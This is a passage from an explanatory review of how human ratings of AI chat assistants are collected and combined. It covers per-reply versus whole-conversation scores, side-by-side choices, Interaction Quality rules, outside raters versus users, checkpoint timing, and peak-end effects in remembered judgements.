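Scoring each reply looks far more sensitive than scoring the whole conversation, but the size of the advantage depends on how the researchers ran their statistical tests. Thirty-two conversations contain about 480 replies from each chatbot, and Finch and colleagues don't say whether they treated these as 480 separate results or averaged them by conversation into 32. For the behaviour labels, they used a test that compares proportions of yes/no answers, which suggests they counted individual replies.

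If the tests treated replies as independent, they overstated the evidence. Suppose scores within a conversation have a correlation of only 0.2. By the effective sample size formula given earlier, 480 replies are then worth about 126 independent ones. A test that ignores this correlation would find a difference between two equally good chatbots about 31% of the time instead of 5%, or about two false differences on average across six such pairs. If the tests used conversation averages, the advantage is real and probably comes from averaging out mistakes in the individual scores.

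Smith and colleagues counted individual replies as separate observations when they estimated how many hours of work each method needed to reach a significant result. For choices after each reply, the resulting error was probably limited. If the five choices in a conversation had been independent, majority voting would have given BlenderBot 3B about 77% of conversations on average across the nine rows of their table. It won 74%, which suggests a correlation of roughly 0.1 between choices in the same conversation. With that correlation, the method needs about 40% more conversations than they estimated. The correction should be larger for ratings after each reply, since workers tended to mark all of a chatbot's replies the same way.

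None of this affects the comparison between scoring a conversation and choosing between two conversations, because each method gives one result per conversation or pair. Scoring showed statistically significant differences at the 5% level between more pairs of chatbots than choosing did on seven of the eight qualities, and the two methods tied on overall quality.

### Scores against choices

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Smith and colleagues got their strongest results for side-by-side choices when people chose between replies mid-conversation, which Finch and colleagues did not test. For finished conversations, scores also did better than choices in six of the nine rows of Smith and colleagues' table. The exceptions are the three length rows, where seeing both chatbots together mattered most.

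The number of judgements differed too. Smith and colleagues collected an average of 324 choices between conversations for each pair of chatbots on each question, partly by reusing each conversation in several pairings, compared with 68 final scores per chatbot. Finch and colleagues compared 32 choices with 32 scores per chatbot. When the numbers are equal, choices can miss differences that scores detect, because they record which conversation was better but not by how much. With 32 scores per chatbot, a difference of about half a standard deviation is statistically significant. A chatbot that is better by that much would win about 64% of comparisons, but a test that counts only wins needs 23 out of 32, or 72%, to reach significance.

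The estimated differences between chatbots also varied less from one group of raters to another with scores than with choices. Finch and colleagues found this when they had chatbot developers, students and paid annotators judge the same set of conversations. For individual conversations, neither method had a clear advantage. Some groups were small, though. There were only three developers, and they judged 72 pairs.

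The best evidence for side-by-side choices comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, in which the same experts judged 150 Chinese paintings by choosing between pairs and by rating each painting from 1 to 5. The experts agreed more on the order of the paintings when they made choices (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they gave ratings (0.697). There were about 12 times as many choices as ratings, but choices kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the numbers. This result differs from Finch and colleagues', perhaps because two paintings are easier to compare than two 30-message conversations on different topics.

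Side-by-side choices can't show whether either option is good, so the painting study used choices to rank the options and ratings to set the scale.

### When the conversations diverge

Two assistants are hard to compare late in a conversation because their conversations have diverged by then. Suppose one assistant breaks the formula in the spreadsheet example at exchange 5 and the other does not. At exchange 6, the first user asks why the totals are wrong, while the second asks for a chart, so the assistants are answering different requests. Finch and colleagues left out choices between individual replies for this reason, since a fair test requires identical histories.

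Researchers have found several ways around the problem, each with drawbacks. In Smith and colleagues' method, the reply the user chooses becomes part of the shared history for both assistants. If the user rejects the reply with the broken formula, the mistake doesn't enter that history, so the assistant that made it never has to recover from it. Each assistant also continues from replies the other wrote, so the method can miss an assistant's tendency to repeat or contradict itself.

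Petrova and colleagues instead sent each of the user's messages to both assistants and kept each assistant's own replies in its conversation history. They argue that separate conversations would diverge too far to compare fairly. But a follow-up message may suit only one assistant. If one asks which column holds the rent and the other has already found it, the user's answer helps the first but doesn't make sense as a reply to the second. The median conversation had six turns, so the study provides little evidence about how such mismatches build up over longer ones.

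A third approach fixes the conversation history in advance. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people judged each pair of replies to the same emotional-support dialogue. Their agreement was fairly high, at 0.673 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* had models, including GPT-5, write the next message in dialogues by professional scriptwriters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which uses AI judges, fixes earlier replies in some tests and keeps each model's own replies in others. A fixed history makes the comparison fair, but because the assistant is continuing someone else's conversation, it doesn't test how the assistant copes with its own earlier mistakes.

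Periodic ratings don't require the assistants being compared to share a conversation history. A developer can randomly assign users to two assistants and compare average ratings at exchange 12, which can then reflect the effects of what each assistant did at exchange 5. This requires more conversations, because differences between users and tasks no longer cancel out. Finch and colleagues calculate that 100 conversations per chatbot give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points if scores have a standard deviation of 1.

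### Newer assistants

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with assistants from 2025 or 2026. The older chatbots made frequent and obvious errors; Finch and colleagues' annotators found violations of common sense in about 15–20% of replies. Differences between current assistants are often subtler, so the old win rates are a poor guide to how many ratings a developer would need today.

Before choosing side-by-side comparison, Petrova and colleagues ran a pilot in which 514 people each completed six tasks with six different models and rated the models on 30 scales. Many of the ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers could not statistically separate task effectiveness from reasoning, so they merged the scales into four qualities. These qualities still produced different rankings in the main study's comparisons. For example, Grok 3 came second of 28 models on task performance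 but eighth on communication style.

Annotators still agree more on yes-or-no questions than on graded ones. In *MEDAL* (2025), annotators marked whether chatbots' replies had particular faults and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. They agreed in over 89% of cases on average, and in over 95% on whether replies were unsafe or factually wrong. These figures are not corrected for chance, so agreement on rare faults looks better than it is.

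*ToolTurns* (2026) tested assistants that use software tools over several requests. People and an AI judge agreed fairly well on whether the assistant had completed the task (kappa 0.68) and less well on five aspects of dialogue quality (weighted kappa 0.53). The assistants' rankings on task completion and dialogue quality were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.23). Every assistant completed fewer than 40% of its dialogues, so an assistant can score well for how it conducts a conversation while usually failing to do what the user asked.

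## Conversations rated exchange by exchange, by users and by outside raters

To notice a conversation going wrong, an operator needs a trustworthy score partway through it, which neither a final rating nor a side-by-side choice provides. Researchers studying telephone systems worked on this problem first. *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction* (Schmitt, Schatz and Minker, 2011) introduced a measure called Interaction Quality. Three outside raters scored all 4,885 exchanges in 200 calls to Let's Go, a service that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. They used a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and based each score on the whole call up to that point.

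### Sixteen rules for scoring a call

The raters followed 16 written rules. Every call starts at 5, on the assumption that callers are content until something goes wrong. The score normally moves by at most one point per exchange. Raters may lower it by two points if the caller suddenly becomes frustrated or very angry, and may drop it straight to 1 if the call collapses, for instance because a frustrated caller hangs up. They may raise it by two points if the caller realises that they caused the trouble and succeeds by changing their approach. After a long bad stretch, the score should recover slowly.

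The one-point rule keeps raters' scores close together. Two raters who both gave the last exchange a 5 can normally differ by at most one point on the next exchange and two points on the one after. The rule can also make a failure look milder than it was. In the spreadsheet conversation, a rater who had given 5 until the formula broke could go down to 4 and then 3 before the repair, so the lowest score would be "fair" even though the totals were wrong in both exchanges.

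Raters who pay no attention can still agree if they start from the same score and change it in small steps. Suppose two people score calls of 25 exchanges, about the average length in this study, without listening to them. Each gives a 5 to the first two exchanges. At every later exchange, each has a 15% chance of lowering the score by a point, until it reaches 1. Their average score is about 3.4, as in the real ratings. Their scores have a correlation of about 0.48 because both people give high scores early in a call and low scores late in it.

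The real raters were clearly also responding to the calls themselves, since Schmitt and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of the shared decline in scores presumably reflects a real drop in quality, because misunderstandings accumulate during a call. But the 0.72 probably overstates how well the raters could tell a good call from a bad one at the same stage. Comparing scores only at the same position in different calls, such as the tenth exchange of each call, would remove the agreement that comes from position alone.

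Exact agreement was much lower. Unweighted kappa was 0.31, and all three raters gave different scores on 21% of exchanges. Since there was no majority score, Schmitt and colleagues used the median as the final score.

### The same rules on other calls

The 2006 calls and their ratings became known as the LEGO corpus. *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* (Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues) added 201 calls from 2007, scored under the same rules. *Predicting Interaction Quality in Customer Service Dialogs* (Stoyanchev, Maiti and Bangalore) applied the rules to calls that a company's automated system handled for two kinds of business.

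| Calls | Calls scored | Average score | Kappa with linear weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus information, 2006 | 200 | 3.39 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Bus information, 2007 | 201 | 4.46 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Customer service, devices | 60 | 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Customer service, hospitality | 60 | 4.4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The text of the LEGO extension paper gives a kappa of 0.52 for the 2007 calls, but its tables list that value for both years combined. Agreement also varied between pairs of raters, with kappa for the 2007 calls ranging from 0.40 to 0.59.

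The similar figures suggest that other people can apply the rules about as consistently as the first group did, but the evidence from customer service is thin. Only 20 of the 60 calls for each business had two raters, and calls lasted only five to ten exchanges, so raters who started at 5 had little time to diverge. Scores of 1 or 2 made up about 5% of exchanges in the device calls and 4% in the hospitality calls. If the shared calls were typical, each set of 20 contained only five to seven such exchanges, too few to show whether raters agree on when a call is failing.

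The average score for bus calls rose by more than a point between 2006 and 2007. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues suggest that an improved system may explain the rise, but more lenient scoring could also explain it. A single group of raters scoring a mixture of calls from both years would help distinguish between these explanations.

### One rater or several

Schmitt and colleagues wrote their rules because earlier raters had agreed so little. They cite *Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues* (Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues, 2010), which found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.32 between raters. The rules can't fully explain the rise to 0.72, because the material was so different. The earlier raters used a seven-point scale to score text chats with a program and conversations between people for qualities such as how close the user felt to their conversation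 partner. Raters have much clearer evidence when someone calling about a bus has to repeat a destination three times.

In a second paper from the same year, *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*, the same researchers had one annotator do all the scoring "for the sake of consistency". After each of the program's messages, she scored how she would have felt as the user. She started from 4, the middle of the scale, and was not allowed to read ahead.

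Ratings from a single annotator contain no disagreement between raters, but other people might have rated the same exchanges differently. Higashinaka and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction ratings "may differ greatly among individuals" and that their models still need testing on other raters. Rules like Schmitt's at least leave the remaining disagreement visible in the data.

### Whether outside raters can replace callers

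These agreement figures don't show whether the callers would have given similar scores. Ultes and colleagues tested this in their 2013 comparison. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to the bus service and scored 2,897 exchanges during the calls, and outside raters scored the same exchanges. The weighted kappa between the two sets of scores was 0.5 and the rank correlation was 0.66, though the two sets differed significantly overall.

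Ultes and colleagues conclude that developers should generally use outside raters. They argue that outside ratings are cheaper and similar enough to users' ratings for most purposes, such as letting a system change its behaviour during a call. Models also predict outside ratings more accurately than users' ratings. Ultes and colleagues accept the objection that only users know whether they are satisfied.

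A rank correlation of 0.66 means the two sets of scores share about 44% of the variance in their ranks. Part of that shared variance may come from the scoring procedure, because both sets started every call at 5. If callers' scores tended to fall as calls went on, the two sets would be correlated even if outside raters often misjudged particular moments.

The argument from prediction is even weaker. With the best of five algorithms, a model correctly identified 55% of the outside raters' scores and 50% of the callers', averaged over the five points of the scale, where guessing would give 20%. But rules that make scores change gradually also make them easier to predict, whether or not the scores match how callers feel.

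A model trained on outside ratings correctly predicted only 34% of callers' scores, compared with 50% for a model that used the same algorithm but was trained on callers' own scores. The two models ranked the exchanges almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.61. Outside ratings were therefore nearly as useful for predicting which exchanges callers would score lower, but less useful for predicting the exact scores. The 50% may be too high, because exchanges from the same call could appear in both the training and test data, so the model could have learned from the caller's other scores in that call.

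In Schmitt and colleagues' study, the best predictors of outside raters' scores were running counts of problems such as speech the system had rejected, which suggests that raters were paying attention to these problems. Adding a person's judgment of how angry the caller sounded hardly improved the model's predictions. This fits the rules, under which anger need not affect the score and raters should work out whether the system caused it.

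Outside ratings are therefore a reasonable basis for deciding when a telephone system should simplify its questions or transfer the caller to a person, but they are poor for estimating callers' satisfaction because they leave out much of what makes one caller's opinion differ from another's.

### The latest reply or the interaction so far

Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2019) questioned another part of the scheme, how much of the conversation each rating covers. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, they argued that keeping track of a whole interaction burdens raters and makes it hard to tell which reply was at fault. They asked eight people to pursue 30 goals with the voice assistant Alexa. The users scored Alexa's latest reply for half the goals and the interaction so far for the other half. Outside raters scored the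 recordings over the same span as the users.

| | Latest reply | Interaction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges scored by outside raters | 950 | 700 |
| Rank correlation between outside raters | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between outside raters and users | 0.76 | 0.36 |

One reason the window may matter so much is that raters have to decide how quickly to forgive. Suppose each rater updates a running score after every reply:

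new score = λ · previous score + (1 − λ) · quality of the latest reply

A rater with a λ of 0.2 mostly judges the latest reply, while one with a λ of 0.9 changes their mind slowly. If the two agree exactly about the quality of every reply, and quality varies independently from one reply to the next, the correlation between their running scores over a long conversation is:

correlation = √((1 − λ₁²)(1 − λ₂²)) / (1 − λ₁λ₂)

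The correlation between these two raters is 0.52, and it would rise to 1 if they were asked only about the latest reply. Differences in how quickly raters forgive poor replies can therefore roughly halve the correlation, but they probably don't explain the whole fall from 0.94 to 0.26.

The two halves of the experiment also differed in other ways, including the goals they covered. The points on the latest-reply scale had concrete definitions. A 1 meant that Alexa had failed to understand the user's goal, a 3 that it had partly satisfied the goal, and a 5 that it had completely satisfied it. These definitions left little room for personal taste, especially for requests such as playing a song, which either works or doesn't. Raters also saw the full conversation and had instructions to use the user's reaction, such as frustration or a rephrased request.

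The Interaction Quality rules were also a bad fit for Alexa. Under these rules, raters judge each independent query separately but give its first exchange the same score as the end of the previous query. That may work when a bus query takes 20 exchanges, but six of the eight kinds of task in the Alexa study normally took only one, so a rater following the rule would keep copying the previous score. This may help explain why the scheme produced a correlation of 0.72 on bus calls but only 0.26 on Alexa.

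The experiment is good evidence for the latest-reply method as a whole, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the window. To measure that, raters would have to score the same conversations both ways, with the same definitions and the same access to what the user said next.

### Showing raters the user's next message

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested one of these differences separately. Crowd workers scored 100 recommendations from conversations about films on a 100-point slider for relevance, usefulness, interest and quality of explanation. Some workers saw only the user's request and the recommendation, while others also saw the user's next message.

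In one example, a user asks for a light but thought-provoking film, similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the system suggests *The Matrix*. The user replies that they wanted a Christopher Nolan film. Workers who saw this reply gave the suggestion a lower score for usefulness, because the reply showed which part of the request the user cared about most.

Seeing the user's next message also helped workers separate qualities they otherwise tended to merge. For example, a film recommendation can be relevant but useless if the user has already seen the film, which a worker can only learn from the user. Workers also agreed with each other more, particularly when the original request was vague or had several parts.

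Siro and colleagues' result suggests that some of the high agreement in the Alexa study came from raters seeing the users' reactions. A user who says "no, that's not what I asked for" has nearly given the rating already. Such reactions help raters judge how satisfied the user was, but can mislead them about whether the reply was correct. If a user thanks the assistant for a spreadsheet that leaves out a month's rent, outside raters who see the thanks may be less likely to check the total.

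### Open-ended chat

Raters can disagree even about single replies when the conversation has no clear goal. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) published ConTurE, a set of 119 text conversations with a chatbot. Three crowd workers said whether they disliked, somewhat liked or liked each of the chatbot's replies, considering how relevant and interesting it was. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31, far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

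This alpha is not directly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.94 in the Alexa study, because alpha also falls when some raters give consistently higher scores than others. The three-point scale may also have lowered alpha slightly. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the kind of conversation affects agreement. Raters can usually tell whether Alexa set the right alarm, but they can reasonably differ on whether a remark about music is interesting.

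In open-ended chat, outside ratings also correlate only weakly with users' own ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues studied spoken conversations between Alexa customers and an experimental chatbot. After each conversation, customers could score it from 1 to 5. An annotator later read the transcript, marked each reply as appropriate or inappropriate, and scored the whole conversation on the same scale. The average of the annotator's marks correlated at 0.50 with the annotator's own score for the conversation, but at only 0.16 with the customer's.

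A program that estimated how positive the customer sounded did better, correlating at 0.38 with the customer's score. It used the recordings, whereas the annotator worked from transcripts and may have missed the customer's tone. Ghazarian and colleagues add that annotators could reread the conversation, while customers may have forgotten parts of it before scoring it.

The correlation of 0.16 in the Alexa conversations is much lower than the 0.66 in the bus study, partly because the two correlations measure different things. Each call in the bus study contributed many scores, so a decline within a call that both the user and the outside raters noticed raised the correlation. Each Alexa customer gave only one score, so differences in how generously customers score lowered the correlation. Even so, the Alexa result makes it hard to extend Ultes and colleagues' advice from telephone services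 to chat.

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers held 314 conversations of about 20 messages each with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. Afterwards, the users rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation, how consistent the model was and how closely its style matched their own. Three outside raters, told to judge as if they were the user, then answered the same questions about 96 of the conversations.

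Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25 for every question. Numaya and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to taste and partly to the length of the conversations, since raters could base their scores on different parts. In one conversation, a user excited about moving out west gave a 1 for preference, while the outside raters gave an average of 3.67. They agreed more closely on the model's consistency, which the user rated 5 and the outside raters rated 4.33 on average.

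Users' ratings of stylistic similarity were strongly related to how much they liked the conversation, with rank correlations of 0.75 in conversations about personal experiences and 0.67 in those about factual topics. Outside raters' judgements of style were only weakly related to users' preferences and had no clear relation to users' judgements.

This may be because outside raters cannot sense whether a model talks like the user, or because users who enjoyed a conversation gave it high marks for everything, including style. In the second case, users' style ratings would partly repeat their preference ratings. The low agreement between outside raters also limits what the comparison can show. If alpha for style was close to 0.25, the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.5, and its correlation with users' ratings would not be expected to exceed 0.71. If alpha was close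 to zero, the average would contain almost no information to compare with users' ratings.

### More raters, or the same user's earlier ratings

The average of several outside raters' scores can be stable even when one rater's scores are not. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, estimated the reliability of a single rater and of the average of about five. They recruited 124 crowd workers to rate 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities, and collected 1,053 sets of ratings. The workers read complete transcripts and tried to judge them from the point of view of the person seeking a recommendation.

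| Quality | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction is the same as in the earlier Spearman–Brown example, where averaging ten raters raised reliability to about 0.8. By the same formula, humanness would need about 30 raters to reach that level. The first column shows the reliability a developer gets by paying one person to read each transcript.

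Müller and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, which gave a single-rater reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute the zeros to differences in strictness between raters. That explanation is doubtful, because the formula that gave 0.30 for satisfaction also counts these differences as error, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is sensitive to them too, was 0.28. The zeros may instead come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

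The workers did not rate the 18 qualities independently. Conversations that scored well on satisfaction also scored well on trust and on whether the user would use the system again, which psychologists call a halo effect. Asking outside raters more questions therefore adds less information than it would if the ratings were independent. The conversations were also between two people, one of whom played the recommender. The study did not compare the workers' ratings with those of the people seeking films, so although the 0.69 shows that groups of outsiders would reach similar averages, those averages may not match what the film seekers thought.

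A person's earlier ratings may help predict their opinion more than adding more outside raters would. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, a summary of a user's earlier ratings raised a language model's rank correlation with that user's scores to 0.37. A much cruder method reached 0.35 by finding the most similar earlier exchange in the same user's conversations about other kinds of task and copying the score the user had given it.

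Much of the gain in ordering replies therefore probably comes from knowing how generously a user tends to score, but that was not enough to find the replies that disappointed a user. Users gave 84% of replies a 4 or a 5, so low scores were fairly rare. Wang and colleagues used F1 to measure how well each method found them. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses low scores or raises false alarms. Copying earlier scores reached 0.24, and the best model without information about the user reached 0.30. The model that had a summary of the user's past likes and dislikes reached 0.37, so even the best method missed many disappointing replies or raised many false alarms.

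## How ratings during a conversation relate to the judgement at its end

A rating can reveal a disappointing reply only if its window covers that reply. In the spreadsheet conversation, the assistant breaks a formula at exchange 5 and repairs it at exchange 7. If the checkpoints come after exchanges 4, 8 and 12 and the question is about the latest reply, the user can truthfully answer "good" all three times, and the ratings will not record the failure. Checkpoints after exchanges 3, 6, 9 and 12 recorded it only because one happened to come after exchange 6, while the formula was still broken.

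### Spacing, timing and the rating window

The totals were wrong after two replies, at exchanges 5 and 6. Suppose that failures last for d replies and are equally likely to begin anywhere in a long conversation, and that the user rates the latest reply after every k exchanges. Then:

chance of recording a failure = d / k (or 1 if d is at least k)

A failure that lasts two replies has a 67% chance of appearing in the ratings if the developer asks for a rating every three exchanges, 50% if every four, and 20% if every ten. To be sure of recording it, the developer would have to ask at least every two exchanges.

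Random timing removes a bias, although it doesn't improve these odds. If the developer picks one exchange at random from each block of four, the chance of recording the spreadsheet failure is still 50%. Over many conversations like this one, a sixth of the ratings would be "bad", which matches the share of bad replies. The fixed schedule of 4, 8 and 12 would give no "bad" ratings, and the schedule of 3, 6, 9 and 12 would give a quarter, however many conversations the developer collected. Random timing is most useful when failures tend to come at the same point in many conversations. Its drawback is that it can cover a single conversation unevenly. For example, checkpoints at exchanges 1 and 8 would leave six replies in a row unrated.

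Asking users to rate everything since the last checkpoint covers every reply. It also means that at exchange 8, the user has to judge two bad replies, a repair and one good reply together. The bad replies will probably affect the rating, but how much depends on how the user remembers and combines all four. Psychologists have studied how people do this by having them rate an experience during it and again afterwards.

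### Remembered pain

The best-known study is by Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996). They asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones, to rate their pain every minute. An hour after the procedure, the patients judged their total pain. According to Shadmehr (2013), this later judgement correlated at about 0.6 with the worst pain during the procedure, at 0.4 with the pain at the end, and at about 0.67 with the two combined.

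Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, report a correlation of only 0.03 between the duration of a colonoscopy and the later judgement of it. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13. They call this disregard for length duration neglect, and the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its last one the peak-end rule.

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993), 32 people moved a knob to show how they felt during each film clip, then rated the whole clip. The average of the peak and final knob ratings had a mean correlation with the overall rating of 0.77 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for those two ratings, a clip's duration did almost nothing to help predict the overall rating, even though the long clips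 ran for about two minutes and the short ones for 45 seconds.

These correlations alone don't prove that endings change memories, because a procedure that ends badly has often been bad throughout. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) provides better evidence from a randomised trial of 682 patients. For half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for a short time after the examination, which was uncomfortable but often milder than what came before. These patients had more discomfort in total, yet they rated the experience as somewhat less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9.

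If users judge conversations in the same way, a failure lasting six exchanges would lower the final rating about as much as one lasting two, although it wastes far more of the user's time. Ratings during the conversation could show the difference. But a long failure may become more annoying as it continues, which would make the worst moment worse and so lower the final rating. Kahneman and colleagues similarly found that discomfort tended to build up during the unpleasant clips.

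The evidence for the peak-end rule is weaker than its reputation suggests. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later judgements, but the plain average of the momentary ratings predicted those judgements about as well. The beginning of an experience predicted them less well, and duration had essentially no effect.

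Results from outside the laboratory are mixed. Scharbert (2025) cites some studies in which only the peak or only the end affected the overall judgement, and others in which neither did after controlling for the average. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples in which people's judgement of a day mostly followed the time-weighted average of how they had felt and depended little on the end. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how people remembered a demanding mental task. Repairing a budget spreadsheet with an AI assistant is probably more like these everyday experiences than like a medical procedure such as a colonoscopy.

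### Remembered picture and sound quality

Studies of television pictures are a closer parallel in one respect, because viewers judge the quality of a service. In experiments by Aldridge, viewers rated 30-second clips with coding faults on a five-point scale. A fault in the last 10 seconds typically lowered the rating by about half a point more than the same fault in the first 10. *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) also found that late faults lowered ratings more. The length of a fault made little difference, and the severity of the worst moment was the best predictor of the overall rating.

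Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, turned this recency effect into a rule for combining ratings. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously, and also gave overall ratings to segments of between 10 seconds and three minutes. The researchers' model gives each moment a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end, and treats strong faults as worse than a simple average would. Without the adjustment for strong faults, a version for a conversation of n replies would be:

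overall rating = Σ λⁿ⁻ⁱ · rᵢ / Σ λⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here rᵢ is the rating of reply i, and λ is the weight of each reply relative to the one after it. With λ at 0.8, the two bad replies in the spreadsheet conversation carry 10% of the total weight. If they had come at exchanges 11 and 12, they would have carried 39%. Equal weighting would give them 17% in either position.

Momentary ratings also lag behind changes in quality. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001), listeners took about 10 seconds to react fully to a large drop in sound quality and about 30 seconds to react to a large improvement. If users regain confidence in an assistant equally slowly, some will answer "fine" at exchange 8 even when asked about the latest reply. The failure would then show up in the ratings after all, but the developer might blame the wrong reply.

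These experiments used clips of a few minutes at most, while a conversation can last an hour. Users of a text assistant can also scroll up and reread the conversation before rating it, which may weaken peak-end and recency effects.

### Evidence from conversations

Smith and colleagues had workers rate each reply and then the whole conversation. They used linear regression to predict the final score from the ratings of the six replies, after averaging over preference, humanness and interest. Later replies generally had larger coefficients, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias.

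The result has at least two other explanations. Early replies consisted largely of greetings, which may tell users little about a chatbot. Users' impressions of the conversation so far may also have affected each rating. In the extreme case, if each rating were the average quality of all replies so far, the sixth rating would equal the average of all six, and the regression would give it all the weight even though every reply had counted equally. Smith and colleagues also point out that collecting both kinds of rating on the same screen may have made them more alike.

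Amazon researchers found a similar pattern in 687 spoken conversations that Alexa customers had held with a chatbot and rated at the end (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2021, *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*). Later replies had more effect on overall scores. The average of an annotator's marks for the replies tracked the annotator's own score for the conversation but not the customer's. The group's 2022 paper reported the same result, with correlations of 0.50 for the annotator's score and 0.16 for the customer's.

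Disagreement between the annotator and the customer about the replies could explain this whole gap, so the gap doesn't show that averaging is the wrong way to combine ratings. The annotator gave both the marks and the overall score, so both reflect the same standards. Suppose customers' overall scores also had a correlation of 0.50 with the average of their own opinions of the replies. A correlation of about 0.32 between the annotator's and the customer's average opinions would then produce the correlation of 0.16, since 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.16.

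A larger Alexa study, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), collected 3,129 conversations with 20,167 exchanges. Outside raters scored each exchange, and users scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a neural network to predict both kinds of score at once and to learn from the data how much weight to give each exchange. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with users' scores, compared with 0.63 for an earlier model that used the plain average of predicted exchange scores along with other information. Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06.

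Bodigutla and colleagues report that the network gave more weight to bad exchanges than to good ones. The difference was small in their example of a failed conversation. The learned weights for its 12 exchanges ran from 0.073 to 0.090, where equal weights would have been 0.083. The weighted average of the predicted scores is 2.54, compared with a plain average of 2.65. Another network, trained without scores for individual exchanges, achieved nearly half of the improvement over the earlier model, with a correlation of 0.66. The margins of error are wide, so the study is only weak evidence that users give bad replies extra weight.

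### The worst reply or the average

Individual examples make a clearer case for giving some exchanges extra weight. Bodigutla and colleagues describe a user who books a taxi, then asks to cancel it. The assistant confirms the booking and charges $50. The three exchanges score 5, 5 and 1, which average 3.7, but the conversation as a whole scores 1. The example can't show whether the last reply counted so heavily because it was the worst or because it came at the end.

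Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, argue that the lowest score given to any reply in a dialogue represents the dialogue better than the average does, because a dialogue with a critical error can't be a good one. They had GPT-4 rate more than 120,000 replies in 10,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They did not test this argument against people's ratings of whole dialogues, and they acknowledge that using the minimum gives most of the dialogues a score of 2.

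That is partly because the dialogues are long. GPT-4 scored 8.35% of replies as a 2. If these scores were independent of each other, at least one 2 would appear in 41% of dialogues with six rated replies, 65% of those with 12, and 88% of those with 24. Judging a conversation by its lowest score therefore makes longer conversations look worse even if their replies are just as good.

The minimum rating is also sensitive to raters' mistakes. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's judgements accepted 86% of them on average, and most of the errors were false reports of problems. Users make mistakes too. If a user taps "bad" by mistake in 3% of ratings, the minimum will be wrongly "bad" in about 11% of otherwise good conversations with four checkpoints and 31% of those with 12.

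The table applies four rules to the spreadsheet conversation, with bad, fine and good scored 1, 2 and 3. The peak-end score is the average of the worst and last ratings. In the second row, the formula breaks at exchange 11 instead, and the assistant never repairs it.

| Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Last | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 2.67 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Every reply, with the failure at exchanges 11 and 12 | 2.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
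| Latest reply, after exchanges 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Latest reply, after exchanges 4, 8 and 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Since the last checkpoint, after 4, 8 and 12 (good, fine, good) | 2.67 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The rating schedule can matter as much as the rule. No rule can detect the failure from the three "good" ratings in the fourth row, but the wider window in the last row at least gives some sign of a problem.

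The first two rows have the same mean and minimum, but the user leaves with a working spreadsheet in one and a broken one in the other. Giving extra weight to the end is therefore more reasonable here than with a colonoscopy, where a gentler last minute does not reduce the pain before it. A user who cares mainly about the finished spreadsheet may be right to forgive a fault that the assistant has repaired. The last rating alone is still a poor summary, because a conversation with a repaired failure and a flawless one would get the same last rating.

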